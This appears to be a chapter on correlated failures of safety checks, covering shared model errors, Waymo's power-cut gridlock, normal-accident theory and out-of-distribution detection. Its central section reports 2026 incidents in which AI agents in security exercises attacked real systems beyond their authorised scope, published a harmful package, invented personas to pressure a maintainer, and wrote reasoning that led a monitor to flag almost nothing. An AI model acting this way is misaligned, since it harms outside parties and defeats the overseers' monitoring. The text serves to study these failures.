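Even a correlation of 0.1 makes two checks about 11 times as likely to fail together as they would be if they were independent. That much correlation arises if one case in 1,000 is so strange that every check misses it and the other misses are independent. A third check would then hardly help, because it would miss the strange cases too, and the joint miss rate would stay above one in 1,000. Testing each check separately would not reveal the correlation, because each check misses 1% of cases in every row of the table.

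### Different models, the same mistakes

Models from different companies may not provide independent checks, because they can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. In the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and design.

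These percentages can't be used directly in the backup formula because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. They matter most when a developer uses disagreement between models to detect errors. At a 60% agreement rate, comparing answers will miss six out of ten questions that both models get wrong. Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading others tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked their errors as correct whenever it shared them.

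Automated systems that make similar judgements can also all reject the same people. In a simulation based on real CVs, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, and each interviewed its top quarter. Around 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the rankings had been unrelated. Careful human recruiters would also agree about some weak applicants, so unrelated rankings are an extreme comparison.

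The one-third baseline has a similar weakness, because a well-written wrong option tempts people too. Some of the "wrong" answers that models agree on may even be correct. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at seven questions on which at least 36 of 37 models gave the same "wrong" answer. In six of them, the answer key was mistaken or more than one option was right.

More recent experiments still found strong correlation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. When n forecasters have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

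(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Averaging three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 reduces the variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if they were independent. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research and may not apply to these questions. If nobody could have foreseen an event, all sensible forecasters will miss it in the same direction.

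Voting has the same problem as averaging. If 15 models were each right on 80% of questions and made errors independently, the majority would be right on more than 99%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors, though giving weak models equal votes could also have lowered its accuracy. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user without the answer key couldn't have known which model was right.

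### When every car asks for help at once

A system can also depend on support that its developers planned for normal demand. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go, and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to the state regulator.

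For the first hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. requests rose far above normal, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though the company says some had other causes, such as congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

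A system that copes with single requests can fail when many arrive at once, as some invented figures show. Suppose 800 cars each have a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, independently. They make eight requests a minute on average, with a standard deviation of about three, so a team that can answer 20 a minute almost never falls behind. Now suppose a power cut raises the total to 40 a minute. After ten minutes, about 200 requests are waiting, and a new one takes ten minutes to reach a person. The team's size was based on the average and on the assumption that cars get confused at different times.

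*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight on the Saturday of the power cut, compared with six on the Saturday before. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The city acknowledges that its staff didn't keep these records to evaluate automated vehicles, and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

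Waymo's and the city's figures don't fully agree. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure matches the number of stops, which at most 829 cars could have made. KQED also reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. Waymo told the city's supervisors that it can add operators when demand rises.

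Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Partly speculating, he wrote that operators may have to release particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the remote-help system treats each car as a separate problem. He also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection, but Waymo later attributed the delays to the backlog of requests.

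Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and had seen them work only with a smaller fleet and in smaller outages. But a large power cut was foreseeable. "California loses power all the time," the engineer Missy Cummings said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there don't need to ask for help at each dark signal, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). But on 4 July 2026, Waymo's cars were caught in gridlock again, among more than 100,000 visitors to a fireworks display. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) describes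 a letter in which the mayor attributed much of the disruption to Waymo's vehicles and asked for state rules on major events. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events. If the mayor is right, a repair for power cuts was too narrow, because other events can also confuse many cars at once.

### Whether such accidents are unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are interactively complex, which means their parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows another with little time or slack for anybody to intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even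 if they are rare. He also warned that a new safety device adds another part that can interact with the rest.

The flash crash fits this description well. Programs with ordinary purposes combined unexpectedly, and the worst of it happened too fast for a person to understand. The power cut supports Perrow's warning about safety devices, because the requests for confirmation, meant as a precaution, helped cause the jam.

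Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others challenged the theory by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which seem to be complex and tightly coupled but have very few serious accidents. They credited training, overlapping responsibilities and constant attention to small failures. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested the two views against the history of US nuclear weapons and sided largely with Perrow, because he found so many near misses in an apparently excellent record. Andrew Hopkins objected that Perrow defined complexity and coupling too loosely for anyone to measure them, and that bad management explains even Three Mile Island, the accident that inspired the theory. Leveson and her colleagues hold that engineers can prevent many of the accidents Perrow considered inevitable by designing the interactions between parts as carefully as the parts themselves.

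The theory is hard to test because it doesn't predict how often accidents will occur, so it is compatible with both a safe decade and a disaster. It also explains some of these cases badly. The booksellers' programs formed a very simple system, and anyone who had read both rules could have predicted the result. In San Francisco the danger was foreseeable, and better planning could probably have prevented much of the jam.

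Perrow's account is more convincing as advice on design. A company often can't control complexity, because it can't stop other firms from deploying software, but it can loosen the coupling of its own system. A five-second pause was enough to interrupt the fall in the futures market. A robotaxi that pulled over before asking for help would block fewer vehicles while it waited. Waymo's new way to mark a blacked-out region removes one source of delay, but if somebody marks the wrong region, or forgets to clear the mark when the lights come back on, every car there will receive the same false information.

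## Assuming wrongly that a real environment is a simulation

In 2026, several AI agents in security exercises wrote in their reasoning that the systems they were breaking into were simulated or belonged to the exercise, when they were other people's real systems. Researchers have since replayed the agents' transcripts with small changes. The replays partly show how the agents reached this false conclusion, but they also give reason to doubt that it fully explains what the agents did.

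### Four incidents in security exercises

Developers test a model's hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data called the flag. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the exercises knew the connection was open.

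In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, and brought the total to seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. The instructions never listed which systems were part of the exercise. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block attacks.

| Model | Runs | Conclusion about the systems it reached | How the intrusion ended |
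|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | 1 | They belonged to the exercise. | The model used up its budget. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The company was real but part of the exercise. | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding. |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | The whole internet was simulated. | The session timed out. |
| Internal research model | 1 | The internet was a replica. Later, one company was real. | The model stopped by itself. |

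Mythos 5 planned to publish a harmful package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It wrote that this would be a real attack, and unacceptable, if the registry were real. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that check new packages, but Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

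The research model, which Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5, reached the internet while searching for its practice machine, which had shut down on schedule after 24 hours. It investigated at length whether this internet was real, ran tests, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then assumed that neighbouring systems were other competitors' practice machines and broke into one of them. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

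Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with nearly the same name as a real company. It described the company's website and users as real, but wrongly took the company to be part of the exercise because the names were so similar and the exercise network could reach it. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its practice machine unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but another misconfiguration prevented it from ending the task. It then entered an outside organisation's system, and it considered in only about 1% of its reasoning passages that a target might be unrelated to the exercise.

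### The same evidence with and without its context

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic gave the outputs of the model's commands, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model. These instances judged that 79% came from real systems. In its reasoning during the original run, the model clearly treated only three outputs, about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

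The research model had a smaller gap. Separate instances classified 66% of the evidence from its investigation as pointing to the real internet, whereas the model's own reasoning had classified 31% that way. In 75% of replays of the investigation, the model again wrongly concluded that the internet was simulated.

These comparisons probably overstate the bias. The separate instances had a direct question to answer and saw none of the earlier context, including the statement that there was no internet access. Exercises often contain realistic details, so an output that looks real by itself may still come from an exercise. An agent with good reason to expect a simulation could reasonably still expect one after a few such outputs. But it should count them as evidence that the environment is real, and Mythos 5 rarely did.

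The researchers also interrupted the Mythos 5 transcript at many points to ask the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. That share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of nearly 1,900, and it was near zero when the model published the package. It later jumped back to about 40%, directly after a compaction, a step in which a summary replaces the long record of the agent's work. The evidence can't explain the fall, because signs that the internet was real had been accumulating.

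A model's answers to such questions are not a reliable record of why it acted. They vary with the wording. Telling Mythos 5 that no operator would read its answer raised the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm from 13% to 27%. When the researchers asked why it was continuing despite a possible risk, it fell back on claiming that the environment was certainly simulated in 56% of cases, and it stopped or reduced its actions in only 7%.

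### What changed the models' actions

In its replay experiments, Anthropic edited a transcript and let the model continue from the edit. When Anthropic added signs of a real internet just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one replay, the model wrote that the registry looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

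An unambiguous statement had more effect. The researchers added a line to a command's output stating that the server was live on the public internet and was not a replica. Mythos 5 then abandoned its original route in every replay, but in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope also worked, but its effect faded quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in the record, in 55% when one turn of the model's own work followed it, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a record full of steps towards a goal makes another such step more likely.

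The research model's decision to stop may have been partly luck. When the researchers replayed its run from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, about 43% of runs would end within 100 actions. If the decisions were closely related, many runs might never end. Anthropic is unsure which is nearer the truth. When the researchers inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning stating that the company was real, the model stopped every time.

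A replay begins with the model's earlier misbehaviour in the record, which may make further misbehaviour more likely. In the longer replays, another Claude model made up the results of commands, perhaps unconvincingly. Language models also graded most of the results, and the researchers couldn't check every grade by hand. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute percentages, because grading errors are likely to affect both conditions similarly.

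### How the clues should count

Even an unbiased agent may need several clues to change its mind. Suppose its instructions justify odds of 99 to 1 that its surroundings are simulated. It then encounters five clues, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the clues are independent, the odds in favour of a simulation become

99 / 3⁵ = 99 / 243 ≈ 0.41 to 1

so the probability that the internet is real is about 71%. After four clues a simulation would still be slightly more likely, at 99 to 81.

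Clues that an environment is real may not be independent. For example, if the exercise's builders could forge every security certificate (a digital document that proves a website's identity) with a single trick, five certificates would be only slightly stronger evidence than one. Mythos 5 had more varied clues, though, including protection against automated sign-ups, a working payment page and strangers' scanners installing its package.

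Misreading clues is worse than ignoring them. An agent that ignores all five clues keeps its odds of being in a simulation at 99 to 1, but if it treats each one as three times as likely in a simulation, the odds rise to about 24,000 to 1. Mythos 5 often made this kind of mistake, for instance by treating the variety of real websites it could reach as a sign of a very elaborate simulation.

### Taking the training period for the present

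According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 wrongly decided that the systems around it were staged, partly because their calendars showed 2026. It also did not recognise the organisations that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine.

People use a language model for months or years after its training data end, so a model in real use should expect the date to be later than those data. A model that assumes it is still in its training period will instead treat the real date as suspicious every day it is used. If all real environments show a later date and only half of simulations do, seeing one doubles the odds that the environment is real.

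Other models made the same mistake. The research model speculated that the exercise was running in a sealed replica with its clock set to the future. In one of Anthropic's later tests, a model dismissed the stated date of August 2026 as part of the exercise and argued that on the real internet, "in reality (2025)", the certificates would have 2025 dates.

These are individual examples, so they can't show how often models misjudge the date. Anthropic presents the last one as biased reasoning because it supported the action the model was inclined to take, but an out-of-date belief would produce the same sentence. Checking whether the model also gets the year wrong in tasks where the year doesn't matter could help distinguish the two explanations. Developers can state the current date in the instructions, but a model that suspects a simulation may treat that date as part of it.

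### A simulation that explains everything

A more basic problem with the research model's idea of a complete replica is that no clue could be evidence against it, because a perfect replica of the internet would produce every clue exactly as often as the real internet does.

An agent that uses Bayes' rule can still give such a hypothesis the right weight. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 98.9% for an ordinary, imperfect simulation, 0.1% for a perfect replica and 1% for reality. After the same five clues, the probabilities are about 27%, 7% and 66%. The replica is still a tenth as likely as reality, as it was at the start. The agent goes wrong if it starts with a 99% chance of some simulation and then transfers all of that probability to a perfect replica as the clues come in. The odds in favour of a simulation then stay at 99 to 1 however many clues arrive.

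An agent that works through typed commands receives only text, and another language model can make up convincing text. The fact that nobody could copy the whole internet therefore doesn't make it safe to give a perfect replica a very low starting probability. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of models in this kind of environment at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation. In one run, Mythos 5 reasoned that no exercise could have a genuine certificate for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and sensibly but wrongly concluded that it was connected to the real GitHub.

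An agent therefore can't always tell from the evidence whether its environment is real. When it can't, how it should act also depends on how bad the consequences of being wrong would be.

### How small a chance of harm is small enough

Let p be the probability that a target is real, G the value of completing the exercise if it is simulated, and L the harm done if it is not. Attacking is worthwhile only if

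(1 − p) G > p L

If the value is 1 and the harm is 1,000, p has to be below about 0.1% for proceeding to be worthwhile. In one of Anthropic's follow-up conversations, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%, or less. At 1%, the expected harm is 10 and the expected benefit is 0.99, so with these values the model should have stopped even if its low estimate had been right.

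The factor of 1,000 is only an illustration, and such a strict rule would make testing difficult. Exercises often contain realistic details, so an agent that stopped whenever there was a one-in-a-thousand chance that its environment was real would hardly ever finish one, and its developers would learn little about what it could do.

The agent can also ask its operators, or continue with steps that would do no harm on a real system, instead of attacking or giving up for good. In another experiment, Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if the exercise was broken. The model then ended the task in every replay within four turns of discovering that its practice machine was gone. In replays that started from its investigation of the internet, it ended the task within ten turns only 40% of the time.

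### Reachable does not mean permitted

Whether a system is real and whether an agent may attack it are separate questions. Companies hire people to attack their real systems, and the rules of a fully simulated exercise can put some machines off limits. Opus 4.7 correctly judged whether the target was real, but in replays its reasoning included questions about who owned the target or who had authorised the attack only 1.5% of the time.

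When Anthropic questioned Opus 4.7 at various points in the attack, 89% of the time it said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it had authorisation. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always conceded that it did not.

The researchers also added different cues to the transcript and recorded how often the model went on to interact with the company's system.

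| Cue added | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

The registration record made little difference, as expected if the model already regarded the company as real, but the cues about permission had a large effect. Opus 4.7 seems to have relied on a version of the closed-world assumption, treating a system as permitted if no record forbade it. That works only when the instructions list every forbidden system, and these instructions listed none.

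The model's own estimates should have made it hesitate. When Anthropic asked what the system was, the model gave average probabilities of 47% that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% that it was built for the exercise, and about 25% that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. A one-in-four chance of attacking an unrelated company is far above any reasonable threshold for going ahead.

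### When the internet access was deliberate

A second set of incidents helps separate the effect of Anthropic's false instruction from the effect of the models' own reasoning. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a security exercise with several models in July 2026. UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. In the most serious run, the model submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

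iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes the agent's reasoning that it was probably "actually in 2026" and that GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent was therefore right about the date and the website, but it still treated the people as characters in the exercise. A false belief that the whole internet was simulated can't explain this behaviour. Faulty instructions may have contributed, since in some runs they led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its scope. But agents also behaved this way in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended.

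Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the attack on the open-source project offline. They edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every one of these replays, even with all 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section forbidding the attack, the model still attacked in three of 25 replays.

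Mythos 5 defended its conclusions with invalid arguments. The project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model often inferred from this that the maintainer was an AI agent planted in the exercise. A human maintainer who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of them for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

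They also tested eight models on 100 invented scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to someone outside the exercise in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 0% to 8%. However, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated. Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that somebody was testing their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend). Their restraint might not carry over to situations that don't look like a test.

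### Error, bias or indifference

In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In its view, the models made an honest error, because Anthropic had told them there was no internet access and they believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. The company also noted that its most recent model stopped once it realised its target was real, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

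By September Anthropic had changed its mind. It now held that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and that they were reckless, meaning willing to risk harm to complete it. It also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. The research model rarely stopped in the replays, which weakened the encouraging account of it.

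Honest error explains how Anthropic's incidents began, and it fits the finding that an unambiguous statement stopped Mythos 5's original plan. But it doesn't explain why separate instances of the model interpreted the evidence so differently, or why the model acknowledged less risk as evidence grew that the internet was real. It explains even less of the UK incident, where internet access was part of the design.

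Biased reasoning explains these facts better. Honest mistakes about ambiguous evidence should sometimes favour the conclusion that the environment is real, but the invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues collected never did. This evidence is only suggestive, because the maintainer really existed and arguments for a true conclusion are harder to fault. Calling the reasoning biased also doesn't identify the cause, which could be a drive to finish the task or simply a tendency to stay consistent with a long record.

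The third possibility is indifference, in which the stated belief has little effect on the action. Mythos 5 behaved this way when it wrote that its target might be real and continued as often as before. At five points in its original reasoning, it noted that the next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though none of these came just before a harmful action. But it was not completely indifferent, since unambiguous statements did change what it did. A mixture of bias and indifference seems most likely for Mythos 5, while Opus 4.7 appears to have been careless about permission rather than mistaken about reality.

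Anthropic also applied tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. For 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, one tool described the environment as real. This may mean the model had doubts that its written reasoning left out, but such tools can produce unfounded descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Anthropic suspects that training inclines Claude models to assume they are in a simulation whenever they are uncertain, because many of their training environments are simulated. That would be a kind of label shift. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that it was in a simulation. The rate fell during training, so training does not seem to have rewarded this behaviour consistently.

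When training Mythos 5, Anthropic also left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the two organisations that ran the exercises, one of which built the model. Both have arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to examine their incidents. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote in October that UK AISI was sharing its transcripts.

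The agents' written reasoning made these studies possible, but it can also mislead whoever relies on it. When Anthropic ran one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left only the instructions, commands and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor, like Mythos 5, to treat the environment as simulated.

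## Detecting that an assumption has failed

A check is of little use if it depends on the assumption it is meant to test, as Anthropic's monitor did when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning. A deployed system isn't given the right answers in advance, so it has to rely on indirect signs that an assumption has failed. It can measure how much an input differs from its training data, track its errors on cases whose answers arrive later, or watch conditions its designers wrote down beforehand.

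### Scoring how unfamiliar an input is

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input is of a kind that was absent or very rare in the training data. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used a simple score, the highest probability that softmax gives to any label. If a photograph gets probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01, its score is 0.94. The detector accepts inputs that score above a threshold and rejects the rest. This work gave the field its name, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), and five years later the score was still not trivial to beat.

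The confidence score can help detect unfamiliar inputs even when it is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. A network trained on handwritten digits gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, but it was usually even more confident about real digits, so the AUC for telling digits from noise was 0.90. Subtler differences were harder to detect. A program trained on the Wall Street Journal to label parts of speech had an average confidence of 93% on text from blogs, and the AUC for telling the two sources apart was only 0.61.

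Many later detectors measure distance instead. Before a network calculates its scores, it converts each image into a list of numbers called features. The Mahalanobis detector finds the average features μ of each class in the training data. For a new image with features z, it then computes

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where Σ records how much the features vary, separately and together. Suppose there are two unrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 4, and an image is 4 units from the average on both. Then d² is 16 + 1 = 17, and nearly all of it comes from the first feature, for which a difference of 4 is unusual. The detector rejects an image that is too far from every class.

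### The 2020 evaluation

To compare detectors, researchers usually set each detector's threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, then report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They call this share the false positive rate because they count "familiar" as the positive answer, but it is the rate at which the detector misses unfamiliar inputs.

Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, tested six detectors on more varied data than their inventors had used. The familiar images were small pictures in ten categories. The results for two of the detectors show how much depended on the test:

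| Detector | Network | Miss rate, ImageNet pictures | Miss rate, varied internet photos | Miss rate, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Wide ResNet | 7.3% | 76.5% | 0% |
| Mahalanobis | DenseNet | 8.3% | 73.9% | 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | Wide ResNet | 31.1% | 24.6% | 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | DenseNet | 36.6% | 32.3% | 99.5% |

The Mahalanobis detector did very well in earlier evaluations but poorly when Song and colleagues tested it on 1,000 internet photographs that those evaluations had not used. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network on some examples of unfamiliar images, caught all of the noise images with one of two networks and almost none with the other. With a larger and more varied set of familiar images, a refined version of the softmax score missed all of the noise images, up from less than 15%.

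Song and colleagues also altered the unfamiliar images to deceive the detectors, and in most cases nearly all the altered images went undetected. Training the network to resist such alterations helped the detectors catch altered images, but made most detectors worse at catching unaltered unfamiliar ones.

### Error rates in 2026

Detectors now do well on images that differ clearly from the familiar ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 detectors on networks that recognise the 1,000 ImageNet categories. With one of the most accurate networks, the best detector missed 1.2% of a set of plants, but 48.2% of the hardest of 11 older sets. Some of those sets include images that do belong to an ImageNet category, which inflates the miss rate. On three cleaned sets, the best detectors missed 12.2% to 18.8%.

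Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder set from labelling errors in ImageNet. They found 655 images in its validation data that show something outside all 1,000 categories, such as a small fish called a Denison barb that was labelled as an electric ray. On the same network, the best detector missed 65.0% of these images. People had already mistaken them for members of a listed category, so the figure is weak evidence of how often detectors miss ordinary unfamiliar inputs.

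All of these results also overstate how well detection would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best of 21 detectors for each set after seeing the results, whereas a developer has to choose before the unfamiliar inputs arrive. A bad choice can leave most of those inputs undetected. Hassan et al. (2026) report in *DAVIS* that one detector missed 32% of unfamiliar images on average with one network and 99% with another, so the sensitivity that Song and colleagues found persists. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a new method missed 39% on average, compared with 58% for the 2016 softmax score, but some other recent methods did worse than the softmax score.

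Vision-language models, which match images to written labels, allow a different approach. The detector gets a second list, of things outside the listed categories, and scores an image by

score = (match with listed labels) / (match with listed labels + match with unlisted labels)

It rejects images with a low score. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), which also uses such a list, still missed 61% of the images in one of the cleaned sets. Rozumnyi and colleagues had a language model write the second list by naming close relatives of every category, and the best of eight vision-language models missed 51.3% of the 655 images. That model missed only 6.0% when the list instead gave the correct names of the things in the images.

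The model could therefore distinguish the images well enough but lacked the right names. Naming the unknown things in advance gives a detector a longer list, but a detector that needs those names still relies on the closed-world assumption.

### When detection can be learned at all

Better methods cannot remove the difficulty completely. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 paper, defines detection as learnable if some method, trained only on familiar examples, gets as close as we like to the lowest achievable error when given enough of them. The method must do this for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a stated range.

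Reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs is provably impossible if their range has no limits, because they may then overlap with familiar ones. Suppose a blurred photograph could show either a listed stonefly or an unlisted one. The better answer depends on how common the unlisted species is where people use the detector, and the training data can't show that.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar ones. Fang and colleagues prove that, in this case, standard fully connected networks can learn to detect them only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible digital images is finite, but so large that this helps little in practice. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works everywhere.

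*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the negative result but also identifies assumptions that would make detection learnable. The simplest is that every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate.

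Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may succeed because real data often have these helpful properties. But developers can't verify the distance using familiar examples alone, and the 655 ImageNet images suggest that some unfamiliar things come very close to familiar ones.

### Confidence that does not fall

A detector based on confidence works only if the model becomes less confident on unfamiliar inputs. Good calibration on familiar data does not ensure this. A model that is right 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence may still report 80% in a setting where it is right half the time. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) found that correcting a model's confidence on familiar data was not enough to keep it calibrated after the data shifted. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models worked surprisingly well.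 However, models can agree on a wrong answer, and *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) warns that some unfamiliar inputs produce too little variation in the predictions to be detected this way.

Language models can state how confident they are, but the evidence is mixed on whether this helps with unfamiliar tasks. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predictions partly carried over to new kinds of task but were poorly calibrated there. In *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan, Gatti and colleagues gave leading models very difficult expert questions and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. The models were mostly wrong and often highly confident. They would probably look better on ordinary hard questions,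 because the researchers selected questions that leading models had failed. The models tested are also old now.

A stated probability can also change without new evidence, as Mythos 5's did when researchers questioned it about its target. It can be informative but still inadequate as the only sign that an assumption has failed.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, with a guarantee that the set will contain the right answer at a chosen rate. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) credits Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators with developing the theory over decades.

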